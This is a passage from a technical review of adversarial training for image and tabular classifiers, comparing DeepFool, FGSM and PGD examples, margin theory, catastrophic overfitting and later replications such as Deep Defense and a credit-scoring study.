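Their explanation was that a large enough perturbation can change which digit an image shows. They illustrated this with a handwritten 1 that looks more like a 7 as α increases. The training label is still 1, so the network learns from a wrong label.

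This is better evidence about size than the comparison with FGSM, because the direction of each perturbation stays the same. However, the researchers reported it for only one network, and even at α = 3 the perturbations were a smaller multiple of DeepFool's length than FGSM's had been. They also didn't count how many of the stretched digits a person would read differently. Excessive size also explains the CIFAR-10 results less well. FGSM's perturbations for NIN were only about 12% as long as the images, which is probably too little to make a cat look like a ship, yet fine-tuning on them nearly doubled the test error. So even if excessive size can do harm, it may not explain the FGSM results.

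### Measuring robustness with the training attack

To compare DeepFool and FGSM as measures of robustness, the researchers fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples again, this time cutting the learning rate by 90% instead of 50%, and tracked its robustness with both methods. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

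The researchers concluded that measuring robustness properly requires an accurate attack. But in this test, FGSM was both the less accurate attack and the one the network had trained on. Either could have inflated the robustness score, and the test can't separate their effects.

The same concern applies to the main result, because DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the improvement. This also made the comparison with FGSM uneven, since only the networks fine-tuned on DeepFool examples had been trained on the attack used to test them.

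The ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show that testing a network on the attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. They trained a network on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network assigns the lowest probability. Under the same attack with a budget of 16/255, the trained network was 73.9% accurate, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. When the attack was strengthened by taking many small steps within the same budget, the training gave almost no protection. Accuracy was 1.5% for the trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one.

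They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to make a simple, predictable change to the image, and they believe the network learns to recognise the change and work out the label from it. They therefore advised against using FGSM to measure robustness. The effect was small on MNIST, where a network from the earlier FGSM work leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000.

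DeepFool is less prone to label leaking. Label leaking disappeared when the attack either didn't use the correct label or took several steps. DeepFool starts from the network's own prediction and usually takes more than one step. But the size of DeepFool's error can change when the network changes, as it did when researchers added max-pooling to a ResNet-18. A change that large could account for a 40% or 50% rise in ρ_adv.

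The error could also make the measured improvement smaller than the true one. DeepFool was more accurate on the low-curvature network trained with DDN, so if fine-tuning also flattens the boundary, DeepFool inflates the "before" score more than the "after" score.

A later experiment with a different attack makes it more plausible that the gains weren't just a result of the scoring. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on DeepFool examples. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. This doesn't confirm the 2015 percentages, because the run lasted 20 epochs and used a larger network.

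### No strong rival, and only small networks

The 2015 experiment couldn't compare DeepFool with multi-step training at a fixed perturbation budget, because nobody had yet made such training work. A year later, Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on multi-step examples. The training took a lot of computation, reduced accuracy on clean images and didn't make the models robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

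In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD training successfully on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. DeepFool's 50% gain on MNIST can't be compared with that figure, because the gain is in the average perturbation needed to fool the network, while the 89% is accuracy under a fixed limit on perturbation size. The original DeepFool paper is evidence that DeepFool training is better than no defence, and weaker evidence that it is better than one weak form of FGSM training. It doesn't show whether DeepFool training matches PGD training.

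The small size of the networks is another reason for caution. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, because the boundary it has to learn can be much more complicated. LeNet and the other small networks in the 2015 experiment may have had little capacity to spare, in which case a larger network could gain more from the same training. But DeepFool's perturbations are further from minimal on larger networks, so the training examples would be less like the minimal-perturbation examples the method is supposed to supply. The researchers did not fine-tune CaffeNet or GoogLeNet, the ImageNet networks they had attacked, so their experiment does not show which effect is stronger.

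## Why would training on examples at the decision boundary help, and can they go too far past it?

A minimal-perturbation example sits where a classifier's answer changes. Lowering the loss there pushes the decision boundary away from the original image. Ding and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this changes the weights in the direction that widens the margin fastest. That guarantee doesn't extend to larger perturbations, but training on them often works. PGD training succeeds with perturbation budgets several times an undefended network's margin, so perturbation size alone can't explain why fine-tuning on FGSM examples did so much damage in the 2015 DeepFool experiment.

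### Why lowering the loss at the boundary widens the margin

The result concerns a loss L equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. L is negative where the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and positive where it is wrong. For a given image, let δ* be the shortest perturbation at which L reaches zero. Its length d is the margin, and both depend on the network's weights θ. For the ℓ2 norm, the proposition comes to this:

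∇_θ d = −∇_θ L(δ*, θ) / ‖∇_δ L(δ*, θ)‖

The left side is the direction of weight change that widens the margin fastest. The right side is the direction that lowers the loss fastest at the minimal adversarial example, divided by how steeply the loss rises there as the input moves outwards. An ordinary training step on the minimal example is therefore also a step towards a wider margin. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the proof requires it.)

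To see why, suppose a small change of weights lowers the loss at the old boundary point from 0 to −0.1, which puts that point inside the correct region. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of distance outwards, the boundary has moved 0.05 further away. The nearest boundary point may also move sideways, but the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so a small sideways movement has almost no effect on the distance. Ding and colleagues make the same argument with calculus. They differentiate the condition that L is always zero at δ*, then use the right angle to convert the movement of δ* into a change in its length.

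The proposition has three assumptions:

1. The image has only one shortest perturbation. If two boundary points tie for nearest, pushing one away leaves the margin unchanged.
2. The loss and the norm are twice continuously differentiable near that perturbation.
3. A certain matrix of second derivatives has full rank, which ensures that the shortest perturbation moves smoothly as the weights change.

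Most image classifiers violate the second assumption because they use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so create sharp bends in the scores. The ℓ∞ norm also violates it. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues have a weaker result, that changing the weights in some direction both lowers the loss at δ* and widens the margin.

DeepFool only partly meets these conditions. The proposition applies to the exact minimum perturbation, but on larger networks DeepFool often reaches a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the image. Training on a point there may not move the boundary where it is closest. The proposition also applies to one image at a time, while a real update averages over a batch, and moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another.

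Most training uses the cross-entropy loss instead of L, but Ding and colleagues show that this makes little difference to the direction of the update. The gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of a smoothed version of L, multiplied by the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. A point that the network gets badly wrong therefore changes the weights more than a point on the boundary does.

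### One training step on a linear classifier

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4) and a bias fixed at 0, and the correct class for an image x = (1, 0) is positive. The score is 3 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin is 0.6. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, training on a point x′ changes the weights to w + p·x′, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class at x′. The table shows one step from the same starting weights for each of three training points.

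| Training point | Score there | p | New weights | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, (1, 0) | 3 | 0.047 | (3.05, 4.00) | 0.606 |
| Minimal example, (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | 0.500 | (3.32, 3.76) | 0.662 |
| Fixed budget ε = 1, (0.40, −0.80) | −2 | 0.881 | (3.35, 3.30) | 0.713 |

Training on the clean image barely moves the boundary, because the classifier is already confident there and p is tiny. Training on the minimal example widens the margin about ten times as much. The ε = 1 example widens it even more, which at first seems to contradict the proposition.

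The table is consistent with the proposition, which is about the direction of the update, because the table also reflects the update's size. The three training points differ only by multiples of w. Adding a multiple of w to the weights changes their length without turning the boundary, so all three points turn it the same way, and the gain in margin is roughly 0.128 times p. If each update is rescaled so that the weights move equally far (0.79, the length of the largest update), the minimal example gives a new margin of 0.717, slightly larger than the 0.713 for the ε = 1 example and the 0.688 for the clean image.

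The calculation shows why ordinary training does so little to widen the margin of an image that the classifier already gets right. It also shows that overshooting the boundary isn't harmful in itself, but not whether overshooting is safe in a neural network. A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so raising the score at a distant point must also move the part nearest the image. A network's boundary can bend, so training may correct the distant point while leaving the near part where it was. The example also has only one image, so moving the boundary can't misclassify neighbours from other classes.

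### What training at a fixed budget guarantees

Ding and colleagues' theorem on fixed budgets addresses this bending. The earlier classifier had a score of 0.6 and weights of length 1. Along the straight path to the boundary, L rises steadily from −0.6 at the image to 0 at a distance of 0.6. Within a budget of 0.3 the worst loss is −0.3, and within a budget of 1 it is 0.4.

A successful training step lowers the worst loss within the perturbation budget ε, so the nearest point where the loss reaches its old worst value moves farther away. With ε = 0.3, that is the nearest point where L = −0.3. It lies before the boundary, so its distance is a lower bound on the margin. With ε = 1, it is the nearest point where L = 0.4, which lies beyond the boundary, so its distance is only an upper bound. When ε equals the margin, the point is on the boundary and the step widens the margin itself.

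Raising an upper bound can leave the margin narrower than before. Suppose that after a step at ε = 1 the loss at distance t along the same line has become

L = −0.6 + 1.6t − 0.8t²

The step reduced the worst loss within the budget from 0.4 to 0.2, as fixed-budget training is meant to do. But the loss now reaches zero at t = 0.5, and the margin has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.5.

The two cases differ less than they seem to, however. Raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee a wider margin either, only that the margin stays above ε. The upper-bound case covers only steps that leave some error within the budget. With a large budget, no individual step is guaranteed to widen the margin, but if training eventually brings the worst loss within distance ε below zero, the margin is larger than ε by definition.

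Mądry and colleagues also cite a theorem in support of fixed-budget training. Under this theorem, Danskin's, the gradient at the most damaging example within the budget is the right one for reducing the worst-case loss. Like the margin result, it assumes more smoothness than ReLU networks have. Minimal-perturbation training and fixed-budget training are therefore both well founded for their own objectives, but these results don't show which objective produces the more robust network.

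### What happens at large budgets

Ding and colleagues predicted that a large budget ε would work better if training built up to it gradually, because ε would then be less likely to exceed the margins early on. They trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with PGD at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, either holding ε fixed or raising it steadily from zero over the first 50 epochs. The attacked columns show accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255.

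| Training ε | Fixed ε, clean | Fixed ε, attacked | Gradual ε, clean | Gradual ε, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 85.6% | 46.2% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 47.0% |
| 20/255 | 61.1% | 43.1% | 65.8% | 44.4% |
| 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 58.4% | 41.1% |
| 32/255 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

With ε fixed at 24/255, the network's accuracy ended up close to the 10% expected from guessing, while increasing ε gradually gave 58.4% on clean images. The pattern was the same on MNIST at a higher budget. With ε fixed at 0.45, accuracy was 11.35%, the score a network gets by labeling every digit a 1. With ε increased gradually to 0.45, accuracy was 98.9% on clean digits and 87.3% under attack at ε = 0.4.

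These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that it is the explanation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study had 0% accuracy at 4/255, so even the 8/255 budget is well above the margins that ordinary training produces. Yet training succeeded with fixed budgets of 8, 16 and 20, and the theorem doesn't explain why the trouble starts at 24. The cause could instead be that the task becomes too hard for the network to learn. Mądry and colleagues found that small MNIST networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training. A gradual start would also help in that case, because the network could learn the classes before it had to resist large perturbations.

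Measured margins are more direct evidence. Ding and colleagues ran the C&W attack on 1,000 test images to estimate the ℓ2 margins of CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD at different ℓ2 budgets:

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | Mean margin | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
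| 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |

A budget of 0.5 is more than five times the undefended network's mean margin, yet training at that budget increased the mean about ninefold and raised all three percentiles. Going past the original boundary did no harm at this budget. As the budget increases from 0.5 to 2.5, the mean keeps rising because images that were already far from the boundary move further away, but the 25th percentile falls to zero, so the network misclassifies at least a quarter of the images before any attack.

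The same thing happened on the training images. After PGD training at 2.5, 37.8% of a sample of 500 had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for a network trained with a separate budget for each image. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget training fails to increase the margins of hard images when the budget is large. The PGD-trained network probably misclassified many of these low-margin images, given its clean accuracy of 65%.

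### Were the FGSM examples too large?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the poor results of FGSM fine-tuning on "overly perturbed" images. PGD training can test this explanation because it also uses large perturbations. The table compares the average ℓ∞ size of the 2015 perturbations, relative to each image's largest pixel value, with the perturbation limit Mądry and colleagues later used to train robust networks on the same data. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have scaled their images differently.

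| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Later PGD budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.031 |

In all four cases, the PGD budget is larger than the FGSM perturbations that supposedly went too far. On MNIST it is at least three times the size of the DeepFool perturbations. The PGD-trained MNIST network still had 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack in the study, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Ding and colleagues got similar results at the same budget, even though an ordinary network of the same design had only 2.3% accuracy under attack at 0.2. For nearly every digit, the distance to the ordinary network's decision boundary was therefore well below the training budget.

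Perturbations of this size therefore don't necessarily make a network less robust, but they may still reduce its accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training, so its error rate more than doubled. The 2015 explanation is more plausible for clean accuracy than for robustness.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Mądry and colleagues trained larger networks from scratch, with new examples at every step, whereas the 2015 team fine-tuned small ones for five epochs. A small network with little training time may cope less well with large perturbations. In the magnification test, enlarging DeepFool perturbations made a network less robust, which suggests that perturbation size did matter in the 2015 set-up. But if large perturbations do harm only under some kinds of training, the training must be part of the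 explanation.

### Perturbations that change the true class

The 2015 team also suspected that some large perturbations had changed the digit itself. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured how often such changes are possible. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their algorithm searched the data for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the digit to look more like that image, within an ℓ∞ limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and a digit counted as having changed class only if at least 70% of them agreed on the new label.

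At a limit of 0.3, the algorithm changed the class of 21% of the digits, and editing by hand changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The standard MNIST limit of 0.3 is therefore large enough to change what some digits are. But these perturbations were designed to change how people classify the digits. FGSM and PGD perturb images to raise a network's loss, so they probably change the true class far less often at the same limit.

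Robust accuracy doesn't measure the harm from training past the true boundary. When an altered 3 looks like a 5 to people but the network still calls it a 3, the usual test counts the network as correct. On the digits that had changed class at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. The disagreement increased with the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the digits altered by the algorithm, but agreed with people on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

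Training examples can go too far in this way, but this is unlikely to explain the 2015 results. FGSM fine-tuning nearly tripled the fully connected MNIST network's error rate with perturbations of about 0.11, far below the limit at which a purpose-built search changed a fifth of the digits. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were about 6/255 and 7/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which people reliably misread CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 25/255, more than three times as much.

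That figure is close to 24/255, where fixed-budget training collapsed, so changes of class may have made training at that budget harder. They can't have made it impossible, because the gradual version succeeded at the same budget.

### Networks that learn to defeat a one-step attack

A better explanation for FGSM's failure is that the network learns to weaken one-step attacks instead of moving the boundary away and becoming robust. The label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in FGSM-trained networks is an early sign of this. They traced it to the attack's use of the correct label, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used that label. After one-step training, the loss gradient at a clean image has little relation to the gradient a short distance away, so a full step along the first gradient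 can lower the loss.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named a severe form of this problem catastrophic overfitting. They showed that FGSM training could produce robust networks quickly if each attack started from a random point in the allowed ball. But in many variants, the network overfitted to the FGSM examples within a couple of epochs and lost its robustness to PGD. To avoid this, they kept testing the network with PGD during training and stopped before its robustness collapsed.

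In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) studied what happens to the decision boundary by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the fast method at a budget of 8/255. The trained model's accuracy was 84.5% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

They then tested 100 points along the FGSM step for each image. The collapsed network often classified the original image and the end of the full step correctly, but misclassified points in between. Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion. It appeared when PGD accuracy dropped at around epoch 22, disappeared when accuracy recovered, and returned with the final collapse after about epoch 71. Networks trained with multi-step attacks showed no distortion.

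This is a more extreme version of the shrinking margin in the fixed-budget theorem. FGSM training improves the network at the far end of the step, but errors appear closer to the image, at points it never tests. PGD training has some protection because it searches the whole ball and can find these nearer errors.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) confirms that the errors move closer to the original inputs. In a 30-epoch FGSM training run at 8/255, robustness peaked at epoch 15. From about epoch 23, a multi-step attack's perturbations shrank as accuracy under PGD fell.

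The 2015 experiment fits this pattern quite well. After NIN was fine-tuned on FGSM examples, measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the improvement, while measuring it with DeepFool showed an early loss. We would expect this if the network had become accurate at the end of the FGSM step but vulnerable closer to the original image. The fine-tuning also left out clean images, so the network had no training points between the original image and the distant example. The same gap could explain the result of the magnification test, since a magnified DeepFool example also lies well beyond the nearest error. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't test the points in between, so this remains a conjecture.

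### Reuse of old examples

The 2015 team's reuse of stored examples probably weakened the FGSM training too. Mądry and colleagues report that training a network on examples made against similar networks doesn't protect it from PGD attacks made against it directly. Stored examples are a milder case of this problem because they come from an earlier version of the same network.

Reuse alone can't explain the difference between DeepFool and FGSM, since the DeepFool run also reused its examples and still improved robustness. But reuse may have hurt the FGSM run more, because its stored examples started several margins away from the boundary. The stored DeepFool examples started on the boundary, where training should help according to the margin result. Repeating the 2015 comparison with new FGSM examples at every step would separate the effect of reuse from the effect of distance, but no published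 experiment seems to have done this.

### Is the problem the size of the step or its direction?

Some evidence on catastrophic overfitting supports a milder version of the "overly perturbed" explanation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that starting FGSM from a random point makes the final perturbation slightly shorter on average, equivalent to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Training with plain FGSM at 7/255 avoided catastrophic overfitting and gave the same robustness as the random-start method.

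The direction of a perturbation also affects whether training collapses. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an experiment that kept the length of the perturbation constant and varied its direction. Each perturbation began at a random point, took a step of 25%, 50% or 75% of the budget, and was then stretched to the ℓ2 length of a full FGSM perturbation. At a budget of 12/255, training collapsed with the 75% step but not with the two shorter ones.

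The largest usable step size also varies from image to image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports training on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, with images grouped by the size of their loss gradient. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. A likely reason is that the boundary is closer where the score is steeper, so a fixed step overshoots it further on those images.

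Kim and colleagues turned this into a training method that resembles minimal-perturbation training. They compute the usual one-step FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255, then test a few evenly spaced points along it. They train on the first point that the network misclassifies, or on the clean image if the network already misclassifies that. If the network classifies every point correctly, they use the full step. The method therefore looks for the smallest tested step in the FGSM direction that fools the network, whereas DeepFool also looks for a better direction.

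The table gives results on CIFAR-10 test images after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs. The image-by-image version tested three points per image.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, fixed size | 84.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| One step, sized for each image | 87.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

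Choosing the perturbation size for each image prevented the collapse with very little extra computation. It worked because fitting the step to each image meant that training included the nearest error along the line. The average training perturbation also grew as the network improved, like the gradual budgets in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but this growth alone did not prevent the collapse. Ordinary one-step training still collapsed when Kim and colleagues gave it the same average size at each epoch but applied it equally to every image.

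This is good evidence for training near the boundary when the attack takes only one step. It doesn't show that large perturbations are themselves harmful, because the method uses the full 8/255 when it finds no nearer error. It also doesn't show that boundary examples are better than strong fixed-budget ones, since seven-step PGD was still about seven percentage points more robust. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes a later one-step method that also avoided the collapse and was more robust than Kim and colleagues' method at larger training budgets. This later method makes the loss closer to linear around each image, so a full step is less likely to jump over an error.

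## What have later tests of DeepFool training data found?

Later experiments support the 2015 finding that fine-tuning on DeepFool examples makes a network harder to fool than an undefended one, though the gains are often smaller than the original ones. A 2026 study compares DeepFool training with PGD training, but a problem with its test attacks makes the result hard to trust.

### Building DeepFool into the loss

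Ordinary adversarial training runs an attack, treats the result as a fixed image and lowers the network's loss on it. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) instead calculates how the length of DeepFool's perturbation depends on the network's weights, then changes the weights to make the perturbation longer.

Yan and colleagues could do this because each DeepFool step, −f∇f/‖∇f‖², uses only operations that are differentiable almost everywhere. The network computes the score f. A "reverse" network with the same weights computes the gradient ∇f, using deconvolution layers in place of convolutions and unpooling in place of pooling. Together, the two networks form a module that carries out one DeepFool step. They chained several copies of this module to compute the full perturbation Δ, and backpropagation runs through the whole chain.

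The training loss has three parts:

classification loss + λ Σ exp(−c‖Δ‖/‖x‖) + λ Σ exp(d‖Δ‖/‖x‖)

The first sum covers correctly classified images, the second covers misclassified ones, and λ, c and d are positive constants. ρ_adv is the average of the ratio ‖Δ‖/‖x‖. Training lengthens the perturbation for correctly classified images and shortens it for misclassified ones, because a misclassified image near the boundary may be close to being classified correctly.

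The exponential makes the method concentrate on vulnerable images. Yan and colleagues found that with a linear penalty, images already far from the boundary dominated the sum. With c = 25, their setting for most of the small networks, the push on a correctly classified image with a ratio of 0.05 is over 40 times as strong as on one with a ratio of 0.2.

For a linear classifier, Deep Defense and training on minimal examples turn the boundary in the same way. The earlier classifier, with weights (3, 4), has a margin of 0.6 on the image (1, 0). This margin grows fastest when the weights move along (0.128, −0.096). The minimal example, (0.64, −0.48), is five times that vector, so training on it moves the weights along the same line. Any advantage of Deep Defense must come from something else, such as recomputing the perturbations as the network changes or emphasizing vulnerable images.

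The method can only lengthen DeepFool's linearised estimate of the margin, which can be two or three times too long on a modern residual network. Training might therefore increase the estimate without moving the nearest part of the boundary, so tests with other attacks are essential.

### A rerun of the 2015 experiment

*Deep Defense* reran the original DeepFool experiment as one of its baselines, using a fixed set of DeepFool examples generated before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lasted five epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives ρ_adv measured with DeepFool.

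| Network | Undefended | Fine-tuned on stored DeepFool examples | Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.111 | 0.162 (+46%) | 0.225 (+103%) |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.205 | 0.263 (+28%) | 0.284 (+39%) |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.031 (+18%) | 0.053 (+105%) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.042 | 0.053 (+25%) | 0.056 (+33%) |

In this useful replication by a separate team, fine-tuning on stored examples helped all four networks. But only the fully connected network came close to the 50% gain reported for MNIST in 2015, and NIN gained 25% instead of about 40%. Clean accuracy rose slightly on every network, as in the original experiment. The largest rise was on the small CIFAR-10 network, from 79.7% to 80.7%, and Deep Defense raised it to 81.7%.

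On MNIST, Yan and colleagues also saw ρ_adv fall as fine-tuning on the stored examples continued, even though accuracy kept improving. The final ρ_adv scores were still above the starting ones, so most of the gain presumably came early. One would expect this if the stored examples become less useful as the boundary moves away from them.

Their supplementary tests help show whether the gains appear only when robustness is measured with DeepFool, which the 2015 paper left open. The next table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations found by the C&W attack, and accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. "Stored" means fine-tuned on the stored DeepFool examples.

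| Network | C&W, undefended | C&W, stored | C&W, Deep Defense | PGD, undefended | PGD, stored | PGD, Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.84 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 33.2% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.40 | 1.71 | 1.84 | 26.2% | 50.7% | 64.5% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 21.3% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 34.4% | 45.5% | 51.1% |

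The gains in robustness are real, but measuring them with DeepFool slightly overstates them. For the networks trained on stored examples, C&W's perturbations grew by 7% to 39%, and DeepFool's grew by more in every case. DeepFool's also grew by more than C&W's for Deep Defense. C&W is a weaker check on CIFAR-10, where it needed longer perturbations than DeepFool did. On the undefended small network, for example, they averaged 0.29 for C&W and 0.18 for DeepFool.

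A higher ρ_adv can bring little robustness at a fixed budget. The fully connected network's ρ_adv rose by nearly half, yet the network still misclassified about 96% of the digits under PGD. The PGD budgets were also small, about a third of those Mądry and colleagues used.

### What Deep Defense was compared with

Yan and colleagues compared Deep Defense with fine-tuning on stored DeepFool examples, Goodfellow's version of FGSM training, and Parseval training, which constrains the weights to limit how sharply a network's output can respond to its input. None of the baselines was a PGD-trained network. Deep Defense did better than FGSM training in most cases, and combining the two did better still. Parseval training was usually worse than fine-tuning on stored DeepFool examples, but on the small CIFAR-10 network it gave a higher ρ_adv (0.034 against 0.031) and slightly higher accuracy under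 PGD (27.9% against 27.1%).

The results favour Deep Defense over fine-tuning on stored DeepFool examples, but the reason is unclear because the two methods differ in their loss, in whether perturbations are recomputed as the model changes, and in how they treat misclassified images. Testing a version of the DeepFool baseline with new examples at every step would have narrowed down the reason.

On ImageNet, Deep Defense raised ρ_adv by 52% for AlexNet after ten epochs and by 49% for a ResNet-18 after one epoch, with no loss of clean accuracy. The paper measured these gains only with DeepFool and FGSM. The ResNet-18 result is less convincing because DeepFool makes larger errors on residual networks.

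Yan and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, with both stored DeepFool examples and FGSM examples. Clean accuracy fell as soon as fine-tuning began and was still unsatisfactory after ten epochs. They suspected that the training needed more epochs and a better mix of clean and adversarial images, since Kurakin and colleagues had lost little accuracy in a much longer run. DeepFool fine-tuning had slightly improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it didn't do so on ImageNet.

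### Fine-tuning on universal perturbations

The team behind DeepFool had already run a related experiment on ImageNet. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built theirs out of DeepFool steps:

1. Start with an empty pattern v and take the first image x.
2. If adding v to x doesn't change the network's answer, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that does, and add it to v.
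3. Trim v back to the allowed size, here a change of at most 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.
4. Go on to the next image, and pass through the set again until v fools enough of it.

A pattern made this way changed the answers of VGG-F, an eight-layer network, on 93.7% of the validation images.

The researchers then made ten such patterns and fine-tuned VGG-F for five epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the patterns, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image. The perturbations were therefore minimal only along a given direction, whereas ordinary DeepFool training also chooses the direction for each image.

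A new universal perturbation computed against the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning but still a poor result. Error on clean images rose slightly. Repeating the whole procedure with ten new patterns and five more epochs raised the fooling rate to 80.0%, and further repetitions never improved on the 76.2% from the first round.

Each round used patterns made for the latest network, so stale examples can't fully explain the result. A more likely cause is that a network has many universal perturbations. Five that the researchers computed for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another, so a network trained to resist ten patterns may still be vulnerable to many others. The experiment covered one network and didn't include another defence for comparison. It gives reason for caution about training on a small pool of shared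 perturbations, but it is only indirect evidence about training on examples made for each image.

### Credit scoring: DeepFool and PGD training side by side

The most direct comparison of recent years uses loan applications instead of images. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and a small transformer to predict whether borrowers had repaid or defaulted, using about 396,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The attacks could change only details that an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income and existing debt, to make a default look like a repaid loan.

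One version of each kind of model was trained on clean data, and the others were trained on 80% clean and 20% adversarial examples. The adversarial examples came from DeepFool, FGSM, PGD or salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some values to their minimum or maximum. One further version used a mixture of attacks. PGD used 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

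The table gives each model's ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Training data | Clean test | DeepFool test | PGD test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 0.904 | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| Logistic regression | DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.858 |
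| Logistic regression | PGD | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.948 | 0.855 |
| Neural network | Clean | 0.901 | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.855 |
| Neural network | DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Neural network | PGD | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| Transformer | Clean | 0.905 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | PGD | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.976 | 0.861 |

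At face value, PGD training works better than DeepFool training. It gives much higher scores on the PGD test and, for two of the three models, higher scores even on the DeepFool test. Neither kind of training helps against noise. The broad pattern was the same for loans from a second platform, Prosper.

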